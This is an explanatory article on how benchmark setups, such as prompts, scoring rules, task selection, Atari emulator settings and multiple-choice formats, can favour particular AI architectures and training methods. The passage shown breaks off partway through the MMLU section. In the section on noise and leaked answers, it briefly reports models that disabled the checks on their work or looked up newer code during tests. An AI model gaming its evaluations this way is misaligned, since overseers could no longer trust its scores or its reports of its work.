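# How Benchmarks and Test Environments Favour Particular AI Architectures and Training Methods

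## How the setup of a test can favour one kind of system

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks stand in for an ability that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models (programs that read and write text) and treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the correct one. Some benchmarks instead place the system in an environment, which is a simulated or software world such as a video game or a hospital's web portal, and score the outcome of its actions.

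A score depends on both the system and the setup of the test. The setup is everything about the test other than the system, including the tasks, the prompt (the text used to ask a model the question), the settings, the tools, the scoring rule and the budget of time, attempts or money. Some setups suit one network design, one learning algorithm or one laboratory's models better than their rivals. A system can then finish first because the setup suits it, even if nobody planned this. Other researchers may copy its design because of that result.

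### From a system to a published score

GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, is one of the simplest benchmarks, but its users still have to decide how to run it. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, lists these decisions and compares the prompts in four public code libraries. All four are worded differently. One ends by telling the model to think step by step, and another requires the last line of the answer to follow a fixed form. The libraries' default temperatures, which set how much chance enters the choice of each word, range from 0 to 1.

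A model's score can depend on the company that hosts it. In Epoch AI's trials, several companies that host openly available models returned empty or cut-off answers, which lowered the models' scores. An agent, which is a model that acts over many steps, also needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries.

After the model answers, a small program searches its text for the chosen letter, and a scoring rule turns that letter into one point or none. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching at least in part, while 17.1% use another language model for some of the grading. Researchers also choose how to average the scores. On a collection of 46 Atari video games, the mean depends mostly on a few games where programs score orders of magnitude above human players, so many researchers report the median. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues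 (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, compared seven learning methods on these games and found that the mean and median rank them differently.

### Which part of a score can change the order

It helps to split a score, measured from the overall average, into four parts:

> score = system effect + setup effect + system-by-setup interaction + noise

The system effect is how far a system stands above or below the average across all the setups tried. The setup effect is how much easier or harder a setup makes the test for everybody. The interaction belongs to one pairing: how much better or worse this system does under this setup than the first two parts predict. Noise is the variation between repeated runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the same thing in symbols. With *m* for the system, *s* for the setup and μ for the overall average, it reads:

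> score = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s) + ε

Take two systems, A and B, under the same setup and subtract one score from the other. Both scores contain μ and β(s), so these drop out:

> A − B = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, s) − γ(B, s)] + noise

When only the setup changes, the first bracket stays the same and, leaving noise aside, only the second can change. A rank reversal, in which two systems swap places, can therefore come only from the interaction. In an invented example, A and B take the same benchmark under two setups.

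| | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| System B | 62 | 66 | 64 |
| A minus B | +8 | −6 | +1 |

System A scored 70 under setup 1 and 60 under setup 2, while system B scored 62 and 66. A therefore went from leading by 8 points to trailing by 6, a change of 14 points. The average of all four scores is 64.5. A's system effect is +0.5 and B's is −0.5, while setup 1 is 1.5 points easier than average and setup 2 is 1.5 points harder. Adding the effects of A and setup 1 to the average gives a predicted score of 66.5. A scored 70, so the interaction between system and setup is +3.5. The other three scores also differ from their predictions by 3.5 points, and the sizes of the four differences add up to the 14-point change. If setup 2 had been ten points harder for both systems, A would have scored 60 and B 52, and A would still have led by 8.

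The setup advantage is how much the score gap between two systems changes when only the setup changes, here 14 points. It does not always change which system scores higher. If B had scored 58 under setup 2, A would still have led, by 2 points instead of 8. The advantage can exist even when both systems are tested under identical conditions, as A and B were each time.

The system effect is an average over whichever setups the evaluator happened to include. If a third setup gives the same scores as setup 1, adding it raises A's average lead from 1 point to 3.3, although neither system has changed. The setup effect, meanwhile, drops out only when both systems take the test under the same setup. Suppose setup 2 is ten points harder for every system, so that there is no interaction. A laboratory that reports A's score under setup 2 (60) beside B's under setup 1 (62) will still put B ahead. The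 same can happen when someone copies scores from two companies' announcements into one table.

Wang and colleagues measured the four parts on real systems. They ran five models inside five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%. If two models ran in the same harness, the interaction could have moved one past the other, but the 12% due to the harness alone could not.

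Reversals are also more likely when models have similar scores. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines how rankings based on human judgements change when a different group of people does the judging. The resulting shift in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks. The study's own ranking of six models did not change, but it contained one large gap, and models on longer leaderboards tend to have closer scores.

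Parupudi (2026) reports a much larger reversal in *There Is No Neutral Harness*. Twelve openly available models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups. Google's gemma4-31b came first when the options were labelled with letters, but Alibaba's qwen3-14b came first when they were labelled with digits and the question wording stayed the same. This happened in all six option orders Parupudi tried. In the setups each model won, gemma4-31b's median lead was 181.5 questions and qwen3-14b's was 98.5. Two other models each came first once, but by only one and three questions, margins that could easily be due to chance.

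### Noise, leaked answers and cheating

Some apparent setup advantages are only noise. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run gives a different score, and the questions are a sample of those the makers could have written. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but found no statistically significant difference between them. Repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much, and on 198 questions a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

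Researchers can distinguish noise from a setup advantage by repeating the test. Averaging over more runs and more questions reduces noise but not a setup advantage, because every run uses the same prompt and scoring rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction formally: random components shrink with averaging within one design, whereas the contribution of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only with averaging across several designs.

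In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeat runs account for about 1% of the variation, and the interaction between benchmark and system is among the largest sources. The 1% is compatible with the 18% in the medical study because *ReasonBENCH* analyses results question by question, so differences in difficulty between questions add to the total variation, while Wang and colleagues analyse average scores. Where success is rare, noise can also account for more of the variation than the model does. On one group of the medical tasks, its share reached 40%.

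Leaked test answers are a different problem, because a system trained on the questions and their solutions can repeat them without having the ability being tested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called that benchmark, a popular test of repairing real software, "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another. Models can also cheat during the test itself. NIST, the US standards institute, found some that looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair, and some that disabled the checks on their work. Dehghani and colleagues recall people cheating in an image-recognition contest, where they gained an advantage through deliberate extra access to the test set.

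Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases from a setup advantage. Replacing leaked questions with fresh ones lowers only the contaminated system's score, which is the same kind of interaction between system and test that a setup advantage produces, so one has to find out how the system got its points. In a setup advantage, as meant here, every system follows the rules and none has seen the answers. Practice with a test's format is a borderline case. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public testing bodies, warns that training on a benchmark's "contents or formats" can raise scores above what a system would get on unseen material. Training on the contents is a leak, but familiarity with the format counts as a setup advantage, because changing the format can remove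 the benefit while the questions stay the same.

### The intended ability or something incidental

The fairness of a setup advantage depends on whether the extra points come from the ability that the benchmark's makers set out to measure or from something incidental to it. Suppose that setup 1 in the invented example uses long documents and setup 2 short ones, and that the makers wanted to measure the reading of long documents. Then A's 8-point lead under setup 1 reflects the ability they wanted to measure. Suppose instead that the setups differ only in the format required for the last line of the answer. Then the lead may show little more than that A's developers trained it to use the format in setup 1.

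Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark makers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". They found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be hard for models to produce. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

Many cases are easy to judge. An Atari game that runs identically every time lets a program score well by memorising a sequence of moves, though the test is meant to measure learning to play. The switch from letters to digits is also plainly unrelated to knowledge of science. It is less clear what went wrong for the losing model in that case, because Parupudi's records do not show whether it chose the wrong answer or gave one that the scoring program could not read.

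GLUE was for years the standard test of "general language understanding", and seven of its eight tasks ask a system to relate two or more pieces of text to each other. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, because it can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. They grant that a method may deserve credit for suiting the problem, but argue that such word-by-word comparison often takes too much computation at scale. They add that a different, equally plausible set of tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks, which process text through small local windows. Whether the Transformer deserves its advantage on GLUE depends on how much of language understanding consists of relating texts to each other, which benchmark scores cannot show.

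### Choosing the tasks

GLUE is an example of task selection, the simplest form of setup advantage because the experimenter doesn't have to change the prompt, settings or scoring. Every system does better on some tasks than on others, so the choice of tasks determines which systems' strengths count. If the two setups in the invented example were halves of one benchmark, A would win by 1 point overall, but dropping one half would give it an 8-point lead and dropping the other would leave it 6 points behind.

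Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models on every possible selection of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. Six different models came first across the 70 selections. The top three varied even more, with almost 60 different versions. Many of the models were variants of one design, though, and probably close in quality, so some of these changes in rank may be noise.

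The pattern also appears outside language. The same researchers compared how 32 image-recognition models ranked on each of 19 visual tasks with how they ranked on all 19 together. The average rank correlation was about 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and on some tasks it was negative. In Long Range Arena, a test of handling long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks the researchers list individually.

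*Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of test conditions can change which algorithm ranks first. It compared seven algorithms that look for unusual records, such as fraudulent payments. The tests varied the selection of datasets, the metric, the algorithms' adjustable settings and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices). Each test usually used 100 datasets picked at random from a pool of 690. Over 1,016 combinations of these choices, five of the seven algorithms came first more than 10% of the time. For a competitive algorithm, at most eight random combinations were enough to find one in which it won.

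Of the two remaining algorithms, one came first once and the other never did, so a favourable test can put a good method ahead of similar ones but could not make a poor one win. The differences among the good methods were small. Even across all seven algorithms, average ranks ran only from 3.37 to 4.88, while a typical algorithm's rank had a standard deviation of about 0.34 places across combinations. The choice of datasets and the adjustable settings caused most of this variation; the metric mattered less and the seed hardly at all. The adjustable settings arguably belong to the algorithm rather than to the test, so not all of the instability comes from the test setup. With around 200 datasets the variation fell to about 0.2 places, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

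Klüttermann and colleagues drew their datasets at random, so the effect is ordinary sampling noise for anyone who draws a new set each time. But researchers in a field seldom do that. They settle on one collection and reuse it for years, so the methods it happens to favour have the same advantage in every paper that uses it.

Companies that build language models have more freedom, since each picks the benchmarks for its own announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A reader of that year's announcements therefore could not compare rival developers' scores on most of the benchmarks. The counts do not prove that developers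 pick the tests their models win, and some benchmarks were new or served a special purpose.

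## Atari games: frame skipping, repeated moves and lost lives

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it more reward. For more than a decade, researchers have compared such agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent sees the screen and sends joystick commands, and the points it wins are its reward. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) list as a strength that the games are free of experimenters' bias because outsiders developed them. But AI researchers wrote the software that connects each game to the agent, and its settings can decide which algorithm ranks first.

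Most of these comparisons include DQN (Deep Q-Network) and Rainbow. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, trains a neural network to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring. It was the first algorithm to reach human-level scores on a large share of the games. Rainbow, from 2017, adds six later improvements to DQN.

### What the agent receives

The console draws 60 frames a second, and its joystick and button allow 18 different commands. Agents seldom deal with either directly. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes what usually happens instead:

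1. The agent chooses a command, and the software repeats it for four frames. With this *frame skip* of 4, the agent makes 15 decisions a second.
2. The software merges the last two of those frames by keeping the higher value at each pixel (*max-pooling*). The Atari drew some objects only on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of old televisions to hide the flicker, so an enemy could be missing from a single frame.
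3. It shrinks the merged picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and hands the agent the four latest pictures together. This *frame stacking* covers about a quarter of a second of play, enough to tell which way a ball is moving.
4. During training, it cuts any reward above 1 down to 1 and raises any reward below −1 to −1. This *reward clipping* lets one set of learning settings work across games whose scores differ enormously.

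Reward clipping can change what an agent learns to do. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent that learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. It knocked the pins over one by one, because clipping made a large bonus count for no more than a small reward.

Three more settings affect the course of a whole game. Most software starts each game with 0 to 30 idle moves, chosen at random, so that the agent does not always begin in the same position. Most libraries also offer only the commands that have a distinct effect in the current game, which leaves 8 of the 18 in Phoenix. In games with several lives, some researchers end a training episode at the first lost life, while others end it when the game ends.

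It is debatable how many of these settings belong to the test. Machado and colleagues call the time scale on which an agent acts "also an algorithmic choice", which would make frame skip part of the system being tested. Researchers have often compared scores from different settings without saying so, partly because rerunning an older algorithm on 60 games takes a lot of computation.

### An agent that memorises its moves

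The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so many games stepped through a fixed list of pseudo-random numbers, one per frame, beginning at the title screen (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*). Human players waited slightly different times before pressing start, so each got a different game. A program that always starts on the same frame gets the same game every time, and the same sequence of commands always produces the same score.

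Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2015) introduced an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It keeps a tree of all the sequences of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. Because the game never varies, one attempt shows exactly how many points a sequence earns. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally inserts a random move to see whether a new branch scores more. It cannot apply what it has learned to a position it reaches by a different route. Even so, Machado and colleagues report that it outperformed the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games.

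Machado and colleagues, several of whom had developed the Brute themselves, proposed a change to the environment that would expose such methods. With *sticky actions*, the emulator ignores the agent's new command with probability 0.25 at each frame and executes the previous command again:

> executed action = new command with probability 0.75, previous action with probability 0.25

A new command therefore takes effect a third of a frame late on average. With a frame skip of 4, there is a 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, chance that it has no effect before the next decision. An agent that watches the screen can correct for these small delays, but they ruin a memorised sequence, which has only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly as planned if it contains 20 changes of command.

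The researchers then trained the Brute, DQN and Sarsa on five games with and without sticky actions. Sarsa is an older learning method, which they used with hand-designed picture features. Each algorithm played 50 million frames, and its scores are averages over the last 100 games it played.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, fixed | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
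| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute fell from first place to last on Asterix and Space Invaders. On Asterix, it led DQN by 3,408 points in the fixed game and trailed by 2,815 with sticky actions, a setup advantage of 6,223 points. On the other three games the Brute was already last, so sticky actions lowered its score without changing its rank. Sarsa and DQN also swapped places on Space Invaders, but that may be chance, because Sarsa's original lead of 50 points was smaller than the standard deviation of 86 between its runs.

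The random idle moves at the start of a game, which were meant to prevent memorisation, do little against the Brute. The game is just as predictable after them, so memorising a good sequence for each of the 31 possible starts is enough. In Freeway, idle moves have no effect.

Hausknecht and Stone had compared several kinds of randomness two years earlier by running two agents on 61 games. Both agents came from the same evolutionary method, but one had evolved in fixed games and memorised them, while the other had evolved with occasional random moves. Adding up to 499 idle frames at the start disrupted the memorising agent but also badly hurt the other. Repeating the previous action at random intervals harmed the memorising agent more than any other treatment did, and had very little effect on the other agent. This selectivity is useful because a remedy that lowers every agent's score also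 makes the test harder in unintended ways. In Q\*bert, for example, a single random move can send the character off the edge of its pyramid, but an agent whose previous action may be repeated can stop pressing the joystick before it reaches the edge.

Some researchers don't consider it cheating to exploit a predictable game. Toromanoff and colleagues mention Go-Explore, which set a record on the very difficult Montezuma's Revenge by removing the randomness during training. Its developers argued for having both predictable and randomized benchmarks. That seems reasonable when the aim is to find one good solution in a simulator, where an engineer can repeat a situation at will. The Arcade Learning Environment, however, was meant to test general competence.

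### Two hours of play

The settings of one competitor caused another reversal. Most Atari agents train for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, although people pick up the games in minutes. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) therefore allowed only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play at four frames a step. Their agent, SimPLe, trained a network to predict the next frame and reward from the last four frames and an action. It practised inside this model of the game, then returned to the real game for more data. By the end it had taken about 100,000 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones.

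The researchers compared SimPLe with a version of Rainbow that they called "highly tuned", but they had tuned it for the best performance at one million steps, ten times as many as the comparison allowed. SimPLe beat it on almost all of the 26 games they tried. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as much play to reach the same score, and on Freeway more than ten times as much. Because of the tuning, this was weaker evidence than it seemed that agents learn faster if they build a model of their world.

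In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides gave a theoretical reason to doubt the conclusion. Rainbow stores its past experience and learns from it repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. If an agent had a perfect learned model and used it only to imagine the next step from situations it had already met, it would learn the same things as it would from replay. An imperfect model used that way should do no better. They suspected that Rainbow could match SimPLe if it also did more learning per step of real play, so they changed three settings.

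| Setting | Rainbow as published | Rainbow retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps between rounds of learning | 4 | 1 |
| Future steps of reward counted in each estimate | 3 | 20 |
| Real steps before learning begins | 20,000 | 1,600 |

The published values suited a run of 50 million steps. In a run of 100,000, an agent that waits 20,000 steps before it starts to learn loses a fifth of the run. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It did better on 17 of the 26 games, even though it learned from 3.2 million replayed samples and SimPLe learned from 15.2 million imagined ones. The researchers had not tuned Rainbow exhaustively.

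SimPLe had meanwhile improved. In the final version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues compared it with retuned versions of Rainbow and called the results "on a par", with each side ahead on 13 games. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), which retuned Rainbow independently, also found no clear winner, but SimPLe needed almost four times as many network updates, not counting the training of its model. Retuning Rainbow therefore turned SimPLe's lopsided win into roughly a tie, which does not show that learning a model is useless.

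The step budget also affected how the methods ranked. Kaiser and colleagues found that SimPLe was far ahead of PPO, a standard model-free method, at 100,000 steps but only level with it at 500,000, and its final scores were lower than those of the best model-free methods. SimPLe's early advantage is easier to defend than the Brute's, because the researchers had set out to test learning from little experience. SimPLe also didn't depend on memorised moves, since it did about as well in most games when trained with sticky actions.

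Kaiser and colleagues kept only the 26 games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow had done better than random play within 100,000 steps, so the sample was not neutral. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, with five runs of each, and their order changed with the subset, even though most researchers would rank the two without hesitation.

### Settings tested on one algorithm

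The evidence is weaker for most other Atari settings. Researchers have shown that changing a setting affects one algorithm's score, sometimes drastically, but they have not tested a competing algorithm under the same change. It is therefore unknown how much, if at all, these settings favour one algorithm over another.

*Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) tested one algorithm, which evolves neural networks, on six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames. The algorithm did best on Breakout and Pong with no skipping, because the player has to move a paddle precisely to meet a ball. At a skip of 180, its Breakout score was always zero. It did better on the other four games with long skips, and did best on Seaquest at 180, when it made one decision every three seconds.

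Braylan and colleagues suggest that an agent can play better when it reacts less often because it has fewer decisions to learn and can more easily connect an action with a distant result. Holding one command for a long time also takes the agent further from where it started, so it explores more of the game. In Space Invaders there may be another cause. The lasers are invisible on every fourth frame, and this is less likely to confuse an agent that rarely looks at the screen.

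With a skip of 60, their algorithm averaged 1,912 points on Space Invaders, against published scores of 1,481 for an earlier evolutionary method with no skipping and 581 for an early version of DQN with a skip of 3. Because neither rival was tested with a skip of 60, these scores don't show that the algorithm itself is better or that changing the skip reverses the ranking.

Castro's experiments in 2025 have a similar limit, in that they tested only DQN. He trained it on five games that other researchers had selected because scores on them predict scores on the full collection. Changing the frame skip or the number of stacked frames had a large effect, as did switching between the full and reduced sets of commands and ending training episodes at a lost life. He repeated each condition five times, so luck is unlikely to explain the differences.

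The lost-life setting deserves more attention than the rest because software libraries handle it differently. Most Atari games never deduct points, so the agent's reward includes no penalty for losing a life. If the software treats a lost life as the end of the episode, the agent learns that no more points will follow and starts to avoid dying. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that this detail, which the DQN paper had mentioned only briefly, was essential for matching DQN's published scores. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a widely used code library, reports that the setting improves scores in some of the simpler games but lowers them in others, where the agent never learns what really happens after a lost life.

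Machado and colleagues recommended against the setting because it gives the agent game-specific information. Eight years later, Castro found that two popular libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, leave it off by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 turn it on. A researcher who trains a new algorithm in CleanRL and compares its score with an old algorithm's score from Dopamine's results has therefore changed both the algorithm and the test, probably without noticing.

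*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) reported that a faster version of Rainbow reached a median of 205.7% of a human tester's score after much less training than usual. For comparison, it listed two fully trained versions, the original Rainbow at 231.0% and Dopamine's at 145.8%. Losing a life ended the episode when the original was trained, but not when Dopamine's was. Dopamine's version also left out some of Rainbow's components, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their scores comes from the lost-life setting. The faster version also received a signal whenever it lost a life. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports a test of another agent with and without that signal on three games, and concludes that scores obtained with it are invalid for comparison.

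### Time limits and superhuman scores

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the combined effect of several of these settings. They retrained Rainbow as Machado and colleagues had recommended, with sticky actions, all 18 commands and no information about lost lives. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, its median score was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% for the original Rainbow paper's results. The drop of 1.59 points was almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN when both were trained the same way. A paper that compared a new algorithm under the old settings with Rainbow under the new ones could therefore have reported a major advance that came only from the difference in settings.

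Part of the drop may instead come from how the agents were scored. The original paper scored the best version of each agent found during training, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged 100 consecutive games. Scoring the best version favours an algorithm whose performance rises and then collapses. Machado and colleagues saw this pattern in Centipede, where Sarsa reached a much higher peak than DQN but could not sustain it. When Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow and DQN under the same rules, Rainbow still beat DQN throughout training.

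Toromanoff and colleagues found that the time limit can widen the gap between two agents' scores. Some researchers stop each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro the agent never dies, so the longer limit gives about six times the score. The team compared Rainbow with their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under both limits and with practically no limit.

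| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 14.86% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 17.09% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% | 24.54% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN was ahead at every time limit, and its lead in the mean grew from 2.8 points to 6.4 as the limit got longer. Part of the reason may be Asteroids, which Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs and Rainbow never did, a difference that doesn't show up under a short limit. The limits also have to match for a fair comparison, because Rainbow-IQN's median with a 5-minute limit is the same as Rainbow's with a 30-minute limit.

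These percentages look oddly small for algorithms with a reputation for superhuman play. The reputation rests on a different scale, on which 100% is the score of a games tester whom DeepMind employed for the DQN paper:

> normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

On that scale the original Rainbow had a median of about 200%, twice the tester's score. The world records have a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow beat the record on 2 of 58 games under its original settings and on 1 under the recommended ones. Replacing the tester with the record holder rescales every algorithm's score on a given game in the same way, so it cannot change their ranking on that game. It does change how the algorithms compare with people, though that comparison is not quite equal because record holders played for hours and the algorithms for 30 minutes at most. With the time limit removed, Rainbow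 beat the record on 3 games and Rainbow-IQN on 4.

Those results date from 2019, and agents have improved a great deal since. Castro notes that some now reach superhuman scores after less than two hours of play, and that many researchers consider the benchmark saturated.

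## Multiple-choice tests: answer letters, full answers and practice with the format

A multiple-choice test has far fewer settings than an Atari game, but researchers still have to decide how a language model gives its answer. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers commonly use two methods to turn these probabilities into an answer.

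In the *lettered format*, the prompt lists the options, and the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. In the *cloze format*, which takes its name from fill-in-the-blank exercises, the prompt leaves the options out. The researcher attaches each full answer to the question in turn and picks the one that the model finds most probable. An invented question looks like this in the two formats:

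| | Lettered format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar? A. oxygen B. carbon dioxide C. nitrogen D. helium. Answer: | Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar? Answer: |
| Candidates | A, B, C, D | oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, helium |

### Scoring the question

Each letter is a single token, so scoring the lettered format only means comparing four probabilities. In the cloze format, answers can differ in length. Suppose the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.30. "Carbon dioxide" has two tokens, and their probabilities have to be multiplied:

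> P(carbon dioxide) = P(carbon) × P(dioxide, after carbon) = 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24

"Oxygen" wins, although the model was almost certain of "dioxide" once it had "carbon". Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long answers tend to lose. Researchers therefore usually take the logarithm of the probability and adjust it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests, list four options:

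> no adjustment: ln P(answer | question)
>
> per token: ln P(answer | question) ÷ number of tokens
>
> per character: ln P(answer | question) ÷ number of characters
>
> relative: ln [P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | no question)]

The relative score measures how much more probable the question makes an answer, which helps when the correct answer is an unusual phrase. In the example, "oxygen" has an assumed probability of 1 in 10,000 without the question, and "carbon dioxide" 1 in 50,000.

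| Answer | No adjustment | Per token | Per character | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.17 | 8.0 |
| carbon dioxide | −1.43 | −0.71 | −0.10 | 9.4 |

The model's answer is the option with the higher number, so all three adjustments change it from wrong to right. No single adjustment is best on every test. Gu and colleagues tried all four scoring methods on 15 models. Dividing by the number of characters gave every model its best result on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, but the relative score gave every model its best result on the science questions of OpenBookQA.

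The cloze format does not present the options together and cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above". The lettered format avoids both problems but requires the model to link each letter to its answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) describe a question on which OpenAI's GPT-3 chose A when A was pizza, and still chose A after they reversed the options and A became French beans.

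### A large effect that need not favour anyone

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks in both formats. The models saw no worked examples, and the cloze scores were per token. These are the averages over all 22:

| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.1% | 62.6% | +26.5 |
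| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 73.5% | 43.9% | +29.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |

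In the lettered format, the average HellaSwag score is less than ten points above the 25% that guessing would give. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cloze version is easier because it resembles continuing a text, which language models learn to do in training. Many MMLU questions, by contrast, ask "which of the following" and make little sense without the options.

This explanation is incomplete at best. When the researchers used each question's grammar to choose its format, scores on OpenBookQA were 17 points lower than when every question used the better format. They got higher scores by training a small program on the models' own results to choose the format for each question. A version trained on the combined results of three models also helped other models, which suggests that a given question tends to suit the same format across many models. The size of the gains is less convincing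 because the program's input included the position of the answer. If that means the correct answer, the program had information that should not be available when choosing a format.

On a given benchmark, nearly all the models did better in the same format, but some may have gained more from it than others. If answer letters raised every model's MMLU score by exactly 23.5 points, the format would have a large setup effect but give no model a setup advantage. Lee and colleagues' averages do not show how much the gains differed between models.

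In the published ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% in the cloze format and its older Llama 2 13B scored 59.4%. In the lettered format, they scored 78.6% and 67.6%. The newer model's lead grew from 0.8 points to 11, a setup advantage of 10.2 points. The scores for each format came from a different source, and both sources labelled them "25-shot" (25 worked examples preceded each question) without stating the format, so anyone who took one model's score from each source would have got a misleading comparison.

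The direction of the effect differed among Gu and colleagues' 15 models. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight did little better than guessing when they answered with letters but scored above chance in the cloze format, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% without. The shared preference that Lee and colleagues found may therefore hold only among models that have learned to use answer letters. To account for this, *OLMES* tests each model in both formats and keeps the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the OLMo 2 models, follows the same rule.

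### Three versions of MMLU

The best-known reversal dates from 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking of them called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code. Three programs for running MMLU were in circulation, and all three listed the lettered options after five worked examples, with slightly different wording. They differed mainly in how they scored the answer:

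- The original program, by MMLU's creators, compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
- HELM, from Stanford University, took the model's most probable next token from its whole vocabulary. If that was not the correct letter, the model got no point.
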